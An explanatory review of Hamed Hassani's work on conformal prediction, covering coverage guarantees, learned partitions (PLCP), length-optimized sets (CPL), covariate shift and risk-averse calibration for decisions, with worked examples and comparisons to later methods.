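# Hamed Hassani's research on conformal prediction and uncertainty quantification

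## What conformal prediction guarantees and what it leaves open

Hamed Hassani is an associate professor of electrical and systems engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, with secondary posts in computer science and statistics, and has been a visiting researcher at Google Research since June 2025. Much of Hassani's recent work is on uncertainty quantification, the study of how to put sound error bounds on the outputs of machine learning models. Shayan Kiyani and George Pappas, of the same department, co-wrote most of this work, and Aaron Roth, Sima Noorani and Edgar Dobriban each co-wrote part of it. ML Anthology lists 79 entries under *Hassani, Hamed*, which also include work on adversarial robustness and on jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse.

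The papers on uncertainty examine when a person can rely on a model's output and how that person should act when they can't. They build on conformal prediction, a technique that Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and others developed from the late 1990s. It returns a set of possible answers, called a prediction set, instead of a single guess. It also comes with a guarantee about coverage, the probability that the set contains the true answer. If the user chooses to tolerate an error rate of α, the target coverage is 1 − α.

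### Split conformal prediction

The most common version, split conformal prediction, works with any trained model but needs calibration data, which are labelled examples that the developers kept out of training. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) implements the method in a few lines of code. The steps are as follows.

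1. Train a model on one part of the data and then leave it unchanged.
2. Choose a conformity score, a number that measures how badly a candidate answer fits the model's prediction. A low score means a good fit. For a numerical answer, the score can be the distance between the prediction and the answer. For a label, it can be one minus the probability that the model gives to that label.
3. Compute the score of the true answer in each of the n calibration cases and sort the scores from smallest to largest. The threshold is the score at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
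4. For a new case, return every candidate answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose a model predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure, with 99 calibration patients and α = 0.1. The threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 errors, because (1 − α)(99 + 1) = 0.9 × 100 = 90. If that error is 6 mmHg and the model predicts a fall of 12 mmHg for the next patient, the prediction set runs from 6 to 18 mmHg.

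The guarantee comes from ranking the new patient's still unknown error among the 99 calibration errors. The model was trained on none of these 100 patients, and if chance alone decided which of them came last, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. The prediction set contains the true answer whenever the new error is among the 90 smallest, which has a 90% chance. Ties between scores can only raise that probability. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) prove in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that without ties, coverage exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration cases. The guarantee also holds for very small samples, but the prediction sets are then useless. With eight calibration cases, the threshold would be the ninth-smallest of eight scores, which doesn't exist, so the method returns every possible answer.

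This argument does not depend on the quality of the model. A poor model makes large errors, which raise the threshold and enlarge the prediction sets until they reach the required coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates give the extreme case, in which the scores are random noise. The prediction sets are then random collections of labels, just large enough to contain the right one 90% of the time, so their coverage is valid but they are useless.

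The calibration cases have to be separate from the training data. A model has adapted to the cases it trained on, so its errors are smaller on them than on new cases, and a threshold based on training errors would be too low. Full conformal prediction, an older variant, avoids the split by retraining the model for every candidate answer, which takes far more computation.

The argument's only assumption about the data is exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from a single population are exchangeable. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, treat the prediction set as the outcome of a statistical test of this assumption. The test attaches a candidate answer to the new case and checks whether the 100 cases could still be in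 random order, rejecting the candidate if its score would be among the ten largest and keeping it otherwise. They also use classical testing theory to rederive the known universality result that any method guaranteeing coverage for all exchangeable data is a conformal method with some choice of score. Getting more than conformal prediction offers therefore requires a better score, further assumptions or a different kind of guarantee.

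### What the 90% averages over

Statisticians call this guarantee marginal coverage because it is an average over all cases. The average is taken over both the systems that calibration could produce and the people they are used on, which matters to somebody who has to use one system on one person.

The 90% figure is an average over calibration samples, but a hospital draws its 99 patients once and keeps using the threshold they produce. If their errors happen to be unusually small, the prediction sets will be too narrow for every later patient. For independent data and continuous scores, the long-run coverage of a deployed system follows a beta distribution, a standard distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. In the example, its mean is 0.9 and its variance is α(1 − α)/(n + 2), or 0.09/101, so the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points. The marginal guarantee controls only the mean.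 *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the lower tail determines how often a bad calibration sample occurs. With 99 patients, about 46% of calibration samples give coverage below 90%, and about 6% give coverage below 85%.

To reduce this problem, Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration cases, which typically keep coverage between 88% and 92%. A user with only 99 cases can set the threshold at the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th. About 97% of calibration samples then give a system with at least 90% coverage, but the prediction sets are wider. These calculations require the draws to be independent, not just exchangeable.

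The average over people is harder to deal with. Suppose the sets contain the truth for 95% of patients in a group that makes up four fifths of the population, but for only 70% of everyone else. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, which satisfies a 90% guarantee. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, imagine a doctor whose forecasts carry a 95% marginal guarantee. Those forecasts could be wrong for every patient under 25 and still meet the guarantee if they were right often enough for older patients.

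We should expect this kind of unevenness from a single threshold. *Conformal Prediction with Learned Features* (Kiyani, Pappas and Hassani, 2024) gives an example in which the answers are noisier for one half of the inputs than for the other. Split conformal prediction covers the noisier half too rarely and the other half too often. The model in the example already predicts the average answer as well as possible, so a more accurate model would not fix the unevenness.

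The patient wants conditional coverage, which means coverage within a subgroup or, in the strictest form, for each individual input. This is easy to get for a few groups known in advance. Each group gets a separate threshold computed from its own calibration cases, and the rank argument applies within the group. But a hospital that sorts its patients by age, family history, symptoms and test results will soon have groups with only one patient, and at α = 0.1 any group with fewer than nine calibration cases gets the set of all possible answers.

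### Why no method can guarantee coverage for each individual

Vladimir Vovk in 2012, and Lei and Wasserman in 2014, proved that no finite amount of data solves this problem when inputs vary continuously, so that no exact input value has a positive probability of occurring. If a method guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α at every individual input, for every possible population, its prediction sets for numerical answers have infinite expected length. Tibshirani and colleagues compare such a method to one that ignores the data, returning every possible answer with probability 1 − α and nothing otherwise. No method with the strict guarantee can produce smaller sets on average.

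The proof in the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues relies on the fact that a finite sample can miss rare cases. It starts with a patient with records x and an absurd outcome, such as a fall in blood pressure of 500 mmHg. It then constructs a second population, identical to the real one except that one case in a million is a planted patient with exactly the records x and a fall of exactly 500. The exact value x has probability zero in the real population, so practically everyone with records x in the second population is a planted patient. A method that guarantees 90% coverage at every input in every population must therefore include 500 in its set for x at least 90% of the time in the second population.

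However, only about one in 10,000 samples of 99 cases from the second population contains a planted patient. The other samples look just like samples from the real population, so the method can't distinguish the two populations. It must therefore include 500 in its set for patient x almost 90% of the time in the real population too, and the gap from 90% vanishes as the planted cases become rarer. The same reasoning applies to any other answer and any other patient, so the only safe set is one that contains nearly every possible answer.

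The theorem also shows that a method that holds the strict guarantee for every population returns uninformative sets in every population with continuous inputs, even a smooth and simple one. Such a method therefore cannot give short sets for well-behaved populations and wide ones only for strange populations. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) recounts similar impossibility results for inference on the conditional mean and median.

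Barber and colleagues asked whether the problem could be avoided by requiring coverage only for subgroups above a certain size, for instance 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population. One crude solution is to use 99.5% prediction sets instead of 95% sets. At most 0.5% of all cases are then errors, so even if every error falls in one such subgroup, its error rate is at most 5%. They showed that no method can do substantially better. The requirement is hard to meet because "every subgroup" includes arbitrary collections of patients with nothing in common.

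The theorem does not rule out conditional coverage under stronger assumptions, or weaker versions of it. If answers depend linearly on inputs with normally distributed noise, the standard regression interval has the right coverage at each input. If the relation between inputs and answers is smooth, some methods approach conditional coverage as the sample grows. Barber and colleagues give a method that covers a restricted family of subgroups, such as groups of patients who are similar by some measure. How short its prediction sets can be depends on how complex the family is. Practical research on conditional coverage is largely about which assumptions to make or which weaker version to accept.

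### Three gaps

A method can reduce uneven coverage but, by the impossibility result, cannot eliminate it without assumptions. Hassani's group began with this problem and developed PLCP, which learns from the calibration data which inputs need different thresholds.

Prediction sets can also be too large to be useful, because the coverage guarantee doesn't limit their size. One method may reach 90% coverage with three candidate diagnoses per patient and another with thirty. Tibshirani and colleagues identify the best score in theory, the inverse of the probability density of the answer given the input, but nobody knows that density in practice. Keeping sets small can also conflict with covering all subgroups evenly. Angelopoulos and Bates note that the simple score for labels described above yields the smallest sets on average but tends to cover hard subgroups too rarely and easy ones too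 often. CPL, a later method from Hassani's group, aims for small sets while keeping conditional guarantees.

The coverage guarantee also treats all errors alike and provides no rule for turning a prediction set into an action. A doctor who receives the set "bronchitis or pneumonia" still has to choose a treatment, and missing pneumonia is much worse than missing bronchitis. Hassani's later work with Aaron Roth on cautious decision makers starts from this problem.

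### When the new case is not like the old ones

All three gaps exist even when exchangeability holds. In deployment it often fails, and the 90% guarantee then no longer applies. Suppose a hospital calibrates the blood pressure model on its own patients, and a second hospital with older, sicker patients adopts it. If the model's errors are larger there, a new error is no longer equally likely to take each of the 100 ranks and will tend to rank near the top. If 30% of the new errors exceed the old threshold, coverage is 70%, and nothing in the calibration data would reveal it. Developers can also lower coverage without any change in the population. If they compare two models on the calibration data and keep the one with smaller errors, they are selecting partly for luck, and the model's calibration errors may be smaller than its future errors.

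Conformal prediction can be adjusted for some changes in the data. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, by Tibshirani, Candès and colleagues, develops a weighted version for when the inputs change but the relation between inputs and answers stays the same. The old cases are still informative about the new ones, so the method uses them but gives some more weight than others.

The coverage guarantee does not extend to adversarial inputs, because the rank argument requires the new case to arrive in the same way as the calibration cases. An attacker instead tries inputs until one makes the model fail, which selects for high scores. Coverage on such inputs can be zero while coverage on ordinary ones stays at 90%, and reweighting the calibration cases cannot help if none of them resemble the attacker's inputs. Jailbreak prompts are inputs of this kind, so a guarantee calibrated on ordinary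 users' prompts does not bound how often a language model fails under attack.

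## Fairer coverage, shorter sets and changed populations, 2024 to early 2025

Besides covering easy and hard cases unevenly, a single threshold makes prediction sets longer than necessary. The two-noise example in *Conformal Prediction with Learned Features*, by Kiyani and colleagues, is simple enough to work out in full. The input x is a random number between −1 and 1. The answer is x plus normally distributed noise, which follows N(0, 1) in the quiet half of the inputs and N(0, 2) in the noisy half. The model predicts x, and the conformity score is the distance between prediction and answer. Kiyani, Pappas and Hassani (2024), in *Length Optimization in Conformal Prediction*, start from the same example with the halves swapped. If the 2 is a standard deviation and the target is 90%, a short calculation gives these lengths and coverages:

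| Thresholds | Quiet half | Noisy half | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for all inputs (split conformal) | length 5.23, coverage 99% | length 5.23, coverage 81% | 5.23 |
| A separate one for each half | length 3.29, coverage 90% | length 6.58, coverage 90% | 4.93 |
| Shortest sets with 90% coverage overall | length 3.77, coverage 94% | length 5.89, coverage 86% | 4.83 |

Compared with split conformal prediction, separate thresholds even out the coverage and remove a lot of wasted length in the quiet half, but they don't give the shortest possible sets. The probability density of the answer is twice as high at the edge of the quiet half's set as at the edge of the noisy half's. Moving a little length from the noisy half to the quiet half therefore gains twice as much coverage as it loses, and the extra coverage allows shorter sets. This stops helping when the density is the same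 at both edges, and by then coverage in the noisy half has fallen to 86%.

A method that aims only for short sets will therefore tend to give lower coverage to the people whose outcomes are hardest to predict. Tibshirani and colleagues find the same trade-off in the choice of score. Dividing each error by the local noise level makes coverage more even, while the most efficient score for normal noise adds a term that shrinks the sets where noise is high. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) reports that better conditional coverage often comes with larger sets on real data.

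### PLCP: learning where the thresholds should differ

*Conformal Prediction with Learned Features* presents Partition Learning Conformal Prediction (PLCP), a method for use when nobody knows in advance where the noise changes. PLCP uses the calibration data to learn how to sort inputs into m groups and what threshold to give each group.

The method relies on the pinball loss, which penalizes a threshold q for missing a score s:

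- If q is at or above s, the loss is α(q − s).
- If q is below s, the loss is (1 − α)(s − q).

With α = 0.1, the loss is 0.9 per unit when the threshold is below the score and 0.1 per unit when it is above. Raising the threshold slightly therefore reduces the loss for scores above it and increases the loss for scores below it. These changes balance when 90% of the scores lie below the threshold, so minimizing the average loss gives the 90% quantile. Minimizing it within a group gives that group's 90% quantile.

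PLCP then alternates between thresholds and groups:

1. Choose m and a classifier, such as a small neural network, that gives each input a probability of belonging to each group.
2. Hold the classifier fixed and move each group's threshold towards the 90% quantile of the scores in that group.
3. Hold the thresholds fixed and adjust the classifier so that each input goes to the group whose threshold has the lowest expected pinball loss for it.
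4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. For a new case, draw a group from the classifier's probabilities and use that group's threshold.

The classifier is necessary because each calibration input has only one score, which gives little information about the noise at that input. The classifier can find a pattern by pooling similar inputs. In the two-noise example with m = 2, it would ideally learn to split the inputs at zero. Oddly, the last step can give two patients with identical records different sets if the classifier is unsure of their group.

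Even with unlimited data, the underlying optimization problem is not convex in general, although Kiyani and colleagues describe it as convex, which would rule out false optima. The loss for each input is a minimum over groups, and a minimum of convex functions need not be convex. The same difficulty arises in k-means clustering. In the two-noise example, the best thresholds are 1.64 and 3.29, and swapping the group labels gives an equally good solution. Halfway between these two solutions, both thresholds are 2.47, which amounts to one threshold for everybody. The loss is higher there, whereas a convex function cannot rise between two minima. Training can therefore get stuck in a poor solution, but the paper's guarantees are for the exact minimizer.

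### What the PLCP bound implies

The paper measures unevenness by the mean squared coverage error, which is the squared gap between coverage at an input and the target, averaged over inputs. For split conformal prediction in the two-noise example, the gap is about 9 percentage points in each half, so the error is about 0.008. Separate thresholds for the two halves reduce the error to zero.

With unlimited data and no restriction on the groups, the error of PLCP is at most 4L√(V/(m − 1)), where m is the number of groups, V is the variance of the ideal threshold across inputs, and L limits how tightly scores can cluster at any one input. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. Because the error is a squared gap, halving the typical gap that the bound allows takes 16 times as many groups.

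With n calibration cases, more groups also mean fewer cases per group. The finite-sample bound therefore adds a term of order √((m ln n + classifier complexity)/n), and another for when the classifier cannot express the best partition. If the classifier is simple, the two terms that depend on m balance when m is roughly the square root of n, ignoring logarithms. In practice, the user sets aside a fifth of the calibration data, doubles m until the results on that fifth get worse, and then searches between the last two values.

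The constants in this bound are large. One of the paper's tests uses 15,000 calibration cases and eight groups. At those sizes, the added term alone exceeds 1.4, while the squared error can never exceed 0.81, so the bound guarantees nothing. The theory still explains how the error should fall as data accumulate.

If the squared error is at most p, coverage is within √(p/δ) of the target in every subgroup that makes up at least a share δ of the population. For example, if p is 0.0004 and the target is 90%, coverage is within 2 percentage points of the target overall, within 4 points for any quarter of the population, and within 20 points for any group that makes up 1% of it. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result for individual coverage, because the bound assumes that scores do not cluster too tightly and is weak for small groups.

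### How PLCP performed

Kiyani and colleagues ran four tests, each with a 90% coverage target. The first used 2018 US census records from the five most populous states, with a linear model predicting income. PLCP's coverage was close to 90% in every group by race, gender and state. The researchers also measured how strongly the size of a set correlated with whether it contained the true value, since uniform coverage implies no correlation. PLCP reduced this correlation by 64% relative to split conformal prediction. Conformalized quantile regression (CQR), an established method that trains a model to predict upper and lower limits directly, reduced it by 59%.

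The second test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The model was trained on sharp images, but the calibration and test images had five levels of blur. PLCP achieved close to 90% coverage at each level without labels for the blur. The calibration data included blurred images, so this shows that PLCP can find hard cases among familiar ones. The test did not include kinds of damage that appear only after deployment.

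The third test used artificial data with ten yes-or-no features, each of which added a different amount of noise. These features defined 20 overlapping groups. The competing method was BatchGCP, which Aaron Roth and others designed to guarantee coverage for groups the user lists in advance. The researchers gave BatchGCP 18 of the 20 groups and gave PLCP none. PLCP did about as well on those 18 and better on the other two. This is probably the best argument for learning groups, because a user such as a hospital can list only the groups it has thought of.

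The last test used RxRx1, a dataset of microscope images from 51 laboratory experiments. The task was to identify which of 1,339 genetic treatments the cells had received. Lighting and cell shape vary between experiments, and the images don't explicitly show which experiment they came from. Conditional Calibration, a method by Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, used half of the calibration data to estimate each image's experiment. PLCP used all of the calibration data to set thresholds and matched Conditional Calibration's coverage with smaller prediction sets.

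### CPL: the shortest sets that meet a coverage requirement

PLCP produced short sets in these tests, but only as a by-product. Conformal Prediction with Length-Optimization (CPL), the method in the second 2024 paper, makes length the objective. It looks for the prediction sets C(x) with the smallest average length, subject to the condition that

E[f(X)(1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α))] = 0 for every f in a class F.

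Here 1{Y ∈ C(X)} equals 1 if the set contains the true outcome and 0 otherwise, and f reweights the population. If f is 1 for patients over 65 and 0 for everyone else, the condition requires exactly 90% coverage among patients over 65. If F contains only constants, the condition is ordinary marginal coverage. The user decides how even coverage must be by choosing F, which may combine any finite number of such features.

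The paper turns this into a minimax problem, a contest between two choices with opposite aims. The quantity at stake is

g(f, C) = E[f(X)(1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α))] − E[length of C(X)].

The method chooses the sets C to maximize g and the function f to minimize it. One can read f(x) as the weight, in units of length, that the method gives to coverage at x. Extending a set slightly around y raises g by f(x)p(y|x) per unit of added length, where p(y|x) is the density of the answer given the input, and the added length itself lowers g by 1 per unit. The best set for a given f therefore contains every y with f(x)p(y|x) ≥ 1. Minimizing over f then adjusts the weights until coverage is right for the whole class. Kiyani and colleagues prove that, for continuous distributions, the optimal function f* gives the shortest sets that meet the requirement, namely those with f*(x)p(y|x) ≥ 1.

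In the two-noise example with marginal coverage, the weight on coverage relative to length is about 14.8 everywhere, and CPL produces the sets with average length 4.83. If the user requires 90% coverage in each half, the weight falls to 9.7 in the quiet half and rises to 19.4 in the noisy half, which reproduces the separate thresholds. The user therefore has to decide how to balance short sets against even coverage when choosing F.

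Nobody knows p(y|x) in practice, so the algorithm keeps an existing conformity score and learns a threshold function h(x), often a neural network. The prediction set contains the answers whose score is at most h(x). The algorithm replaces the abrupt jump between inside and outside the set with a smooth curve, which makes gradient descent possible. It then alternates between a few steps that change h to increase g and a few that change f to decrease g. The score doesn't change, so a poor one still limits how short the sets can get.

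In tests on 11 regression datasets, averaged over 100 random splits, all methods were required to meet marginal coverage and covered about 90%. With the ordinary distance score, the average length was 2.16 for split conformal prediction and 1.68 for CPL, but LocalCP, an earlier method that gives more weight to nearby calibration cases, already reached 1.73. With CQR scores, the average length was 1.40 for split conformal prediction, 1.16 for CPL and 1.32 for the best alternative. Switching to CQR scores shortened split conformal sets by about a third, more than CPL did with either score, so the two are worth combining.

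The paper also tested CPL on multiple-choice questions with Llama 2, Meta's 2023 language model. The score was one minus the probability that the model gave to an option, and a linear layer on top of the older GPT-2 set the threshold for each question. At 90% coverage, the sets were clearly smaller than with a single threshold. Both models are far out of date, so these set sizes are only of historical interest. The approach needs the answer probabilities but no access to the model's internals, which would also be true with newer models.

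### Covariate shift without the density ratio

PLCP and CPL calibrate on the population where they will be used, or on user-specified reweightings of it. *Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression* (Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) addresses covariate shift to a new population for which only unlabelled inputs are available. Weighted conformal prediction handles such a shift with the density ratio r(x), which measures how much more common an input is in the new population than in the old one. For images, estimates of this ratio are often poor, and the errors make the coverage inaccurate.

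Their method, LR-QR, minimizes the pinball loss of a threshold function h on the old data and adds a penalty that pulls a multiple βh of that function towards r. The penalty seems to require r, but expanding the square shows that it doesn't:

E_old[(βh − r)²] = E_old[β²h²] − 2E_new[βh] + a constant.

Averaging r(x)h(x) over the old population is the same as averaging h(x) over the new one, which gives the middle term. The method can therefore estimate the first term from old inputs and the middle term from new inputs, and ignore the constant. The slope of the pinball loss is the gap between actual and target coverage. If h can vary in the direction of r, the gap weighted by r cannot be negative at the optimum, and this weighted gap equals the coverage gap in the new population.

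The researchers tested this on RxRx1 by treating each of 14 experiments in turn as the new population. Coverage missed the 90% target by an average of 1.56 percentage points, compared with 2.62 for the best competitor, 4.03 for weighted conformal prediction and 5.36 for split conformal prediction, with sets of similar size. The guarantee holds only on average over the new population, and it fails if the relation between inputs and answers has also changed.

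### The price, and what later methods changed

PLCP, CPL and LR-QR lack the exact guarantee of split conformal prediction. Their coverage is correct only up to an error term, which for CPL shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and grows with the complexity of the threshold function. But the bound on this error holds with high probability for the system the user has calibrated, whereas split conformal prediction's exact 90% is an average over possible calibration samples. There is no such bound for set length. Kiyani and colleagues assume unlimited data when they prove that CPL's sets are the shortest, and they say the argument does not hold for finite samples.

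The loss of the exact guarantee is avoidable. In *Co-optimization for Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, Su, Zhou and Luo (2026) learn both the center and the width of each interval, then run ordinary split conformal prediction on fresh calibration data, using the error divided by the learned width as the score. This restores exact marginal coverage however the learning went. The same last step would work for PLCP or CPL, but it would require setting aside more data and would not make their conditional guarantees exact.

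Su and colleagues also tested CPL. On artificial data with normal noise, its intervals had an average length of 1.51, compared with 1.59 for the best intervals with 90% coverage at every input. But CPL's coverage at individual inputs missed the target by 7.6 percentage points on average, as one would expect from the two-noise example. Their own method, CoCP, missed by 0.7 points with an average length of 1.60. CoCP's intervals were also shorter than CPL's on all seven real datasets. On three of these, CPL's intervals were slightly longer than those of split conformal prediction, though their coverage was more even. The advantage CPL showed in 2024 is therefore not universal. However, CoCP's proof of optimal length assumes that the answers have a single peak, and training it on one large dataset took about half an hour, compared with about a minute for CQR.

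Other papers also pursue PLCP's goal of even coverage. *Colorful Pinball* (2025), which uses PLCP as a baseline, weights the pinball loss by the density of the scores, because a small error in the threshold changes coverage most where scores are dense. In the tests by Su and colleagues with normal noise, this method missed conditional coverage by 1.9 points. *Coverage and shape of conformal highest-density sets* (2026) lists a guarantee for MOPI, a minimax method by Bao and colleagues. MOPI's mean squared coverage error can shrink at a rate of about 1/n, ignoring logarithms, if the user's chosen class of sets is simple enough and contains the ideal set. The best rate that PLCP's bound allows is about 1/n^¼.

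Later work has also extended the theory of set length. Tibshirani and colleagues prove that an inverse-density score, which has the same form as CPL's marginal optimum, gives the shortest sets at any sample size. *Provably Minimum-Length Conformal Prediction Sets for Ordinal Classification* (2025) treats labels that have a natural order, and its optimality result is again for the whole population. *Finite-Sample Optimal Conformal Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2026) extends finite-sample optimality to changed populations, where the density ratio affects the threshold but not the best ranking of candidate answers.

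The subtitle of *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (2026), "When Shorter Intervals Are Not Better", raises the separate question of whether length is the right thing to minimize. A doctor may find a long set of diagnoses that all call for the same drug more useful than a short set that leaves a choice between two treatments.

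## From prediction sets to actions, the work with Aaron Roth, 2025 to 2026

The usefulness of a prediction set depends on what its user will do with it. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas, Roth and Hassani (2025) therefore design the set and the action together. They take an older result about calibrated forecasts as their model. A probability forecast is calibrated if it matches observed frequencies, so that 30% of patients with a 30% forecast for COVID-19 have it. Someone who knows only the forecast and wants the highest average utility should act as if it were correct. This rule, called best response, gives an average utility at least as high as any other rule for turning calibrated forecasts into actions, whatever the utilities are.

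Kiyani and colleagues ask what kind of prediction suits a more cautious person, who wants a level of utility that holds with high probability. Their main example is deciding what to do after a chest X-ray. They used ChatGPT to construct the utilities below, which are illustrative and not a clinical standard.

| Action | If normal | If pneumonia | If COVID-19 | If lung opacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
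| No action | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Antibiotics | 2 | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Quarantine | 2 | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| More testing | 4 | 7 | 8 | 10 |

Suppose a patient has a 70% chance of being normal and a 30% chance of having COVID-19. Doing nothing has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, compared with 5.2 for more testing, 4.4 for quarantine and 2.3 for antibiotics. The best response is therefore to do nothing, even though this has a 30% chance of the worst possible result.

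A cautious doctor can compare the actions by their value at risk, the highest utility level that an action reaches with probability at least 1 − α. With α = 0.1, the value at risk is 0 for no action, 2 for antibiotics, 2 for quarantine and 4 for testing, so this doctor orders more tests.

Computing the value at risk for each patient requires the true probabilities, which nobody has. Kiyani and colleagues therefore relax the problem in the way conformal prediction relaxes conditional coverage. A policy chooses an action a(x) for each patient and states a utility certificate ν(x), a level that the action should reach. The certificates must hold with probability at least 1 − α on average over patients:

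P(u(a(X), Y) ≥ ν(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

The aim is to make the average certificate as high as possible under this condition.

### Why a prediction set is enough

Suppose the doctor knows only that the prediction set is {normal, COVID-19}. Under the max-min rule, the doctor chooses the action with the highest worst-case utility over the set. The worst-case utilities are 0 for no action, 2 for antibiotics, 2 for quarantine and 4 for testing, so the doctor chooses testing. This choice has a certificate of 4, meaning that the utility is at least 4 whenever the set contains the true condition. If the set has 90% coverage, the certificate holds with 90% probability.

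For α below 0.5, Kiyani and colleagues prove that the max-min rule is minimax optimal, meaning that no other rule based on the sets alone guarantees higher utility in the worst population. For any rule, they consider a population in which all patients have identical records and the condition in their set that is worst for the action the rule chooses. Coverage in this population is 100%, so the coverage guarantee does not exclude it, and the rule gets only its worst utility over the set. Max-min may not be the only optimal rule, because the worst population contains only patients with the least helpful set, and a rule that chose somewhat worse actions for other sets could tie with it.

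Sets leave out how likely each condition is, but Kiyani and colleagues prove that, for the relaxed problem, a doctor who knows the probabilities can do no better than one who applies max-min to a well-designed set. From any policy with valid certificates, they build each patient a set of all conditions under which the chosen action reaches the certificate. If the policy orders tests with a certificate of 7, the set is {pneumonia, COVID-19, lung opacity}. The set contains the true condition exactly when the certificate holds, so its coverage is at least 1 − α. Applying max-min to the set then gives a certificate of at least 7, so the set-based policy does at least as well as the original.

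These sets differ from the shortest sets that CPL aims for, because including a condition that the action handles well does not lower the certificate. They also depend on the utilities, so a second doctor with other priorities could apply max-min to the same sets and get valid certificates, but perhaps not the highest ones. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* derives the same contrast for a single patient with known probabilities: maximizing expected utility requires the full distribution, while maximizing value at risk requires only a suitable set.

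### Spending the coverage budget

The remaining problem is to find the best sets. Coverage has to average 1 − α across patients, but it can differ between them. For the patient above, the set {normal} has 70% coverage and a certificate of 10 if the doctor takes no action. Any higher coverage requires adding COVID-19, which lowers the certificate to 4, so the doctor gives up 6 points of utility for 30 percentage points of coverage. For a patient who is 95% likely to be normal and 5% likely to have COVID-19, giving up the same 6 points adds only 5 percentage points of coverage.

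Kiyani and colleagues prove that, when inputs vary continuously, a single number β determines the best allocation. The best policy gives each patient x the coverage t that maximizes θ(x, t) + βt, where θ(x, t) is the highest certificate available to that patient at coverage t and β is the weight on coverage. The first patient gets full coverage if β exceeds 6/0.3 = 20, and the second only if it exceeds 6/0.05 = 120. At β = 60, the doctor tests every patient of this kind whose less likely condition has a probability above 10%.

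The algorithm, Risk-Averse Calibration (RAC), finds β from calibration data:

1. Use the model's probabilities in place of the true ones to compute every patient's set for any given β.
2. Add the new patient to the n calibration cases with a candidate condition y as the supposed answer. Find the smallest β for which the sets contain the listed answer in at least a share 1 − α of the n + 1 cases.
3. Keep y if the new patient's set at that β contains it. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every candidate condition.
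4. Apply the max-min rule to the conditions that remain. The worst utility of the chosen action over them is the certificate.

When y is the true condition, the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, and the algorithm treats all n + 1 cases alike. The new set therefore contains the truth with probability at least 1 − α, and the certificate holds at least as often. Unlike the guarantees of PLCP and CPL, this one is exact for any sample size and any model. A poor model lowers the certificates but doesn't weaken the guarantee. Testing has a utility of at least 4 under every condition in the table, so it provides a certificate of 4 without a model. The model is useful only to the extent that it raises the average certificate above 4.

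### How RAC performed

Kiyani and colleagues tested RAC on a public collection of chest X-rays with these four conditions, using an image classifier that they fine-tuned on 70% of the images. They compared it with best response to recalibrated forecasts and with max-min applied to three other kinds of conformal sets. RAC had the highest average certificate at every α they tried, and a higher average utility than the other set-based methods.

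Best response had the highest average utility, but it took no action in over 60% of COVID-19 cases. RAC at α = 0.02 reduced this to under 10%, while lowering average utility by less than 5%. On MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings, the utility was the user's rating minus 3 if the policy recommended a film, and 0 if it didn't. RAC at α = 0.05 recommended 75% fewer films that the user rated 1 or 2, but its average utility was 15% lower.

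The X-ray comparison depends heavily on the utilities. If a patient is either normal or has COVID-19, best response with this table is to take no action until COVID-19 is about 43% likely. A doctor who considers a missed case a disaster could give it a utility far below 0, which would make best response more cautious too.

### When the worst cases are catastrophic

Value at risk does not depend on how bad the worst α fraction of outcomes are. For the patient with a 30% chance of COVID-19 and a doctor who tolerates α = 0.3, the value at risk of "no action" is 10, and it would still be 10 if a missed case were a hundred times worse.

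Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, minimize expected loss instead. They consider every probability distribution that puts at least 1 − α on the prediction set, and show that the worst expected loss of an action is

worst loss inside the set + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside),

where the second term counts only if it is positive. The max-min rule uses the first term alone. Suppose the set is {normal} and α = 0.1, and define the loss as 10 minus the utility. No action then scores 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1 and testing scores 6, so both rules choose no action. If severe mistakes cost ten times as much, no action scores 10 while testing still scores 6. Wang and Dobriban's rule switches to testing, but max-min doesn't.

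They repeated the X-ray test with both sets of losses. With the original losses, their method ROCP made fewer critical mistakes than RAC but had a slightly higher average loss. With the tenfold losses, RAC's average loss rose sharply at larger α, while ROCP's stayed stable and nearly matched that of best response. RAC barely adjusted to the tenfold losses because its max-min rule makes the same choice for every set under both loss tables. It gives the matching treatment when the set contains a single condition and orders tests when it contains two or more.

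*Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Control* (2026) uses conditional value at risk, the average loss over the worst fraction α of outcomes. For the patient with a 30% chance of COVID-19 and α = 0.3, the worst 30% of outcomes have an average utility of 0 under no action and 4 under testing. Testing is therefore the better action under this criterion, whereas no action is better under value at risk.

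### A guarantee for each action

RAC's guarantee is also only marginal. With α = 0.1, a policy that operates on 10% of patients could miss its certificate for all of them if it never missed for anyone else. Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge that a marginal guarantee may not be enough. They note that their theory extends to groups listed in advance and leave guarantees for each action to later work.

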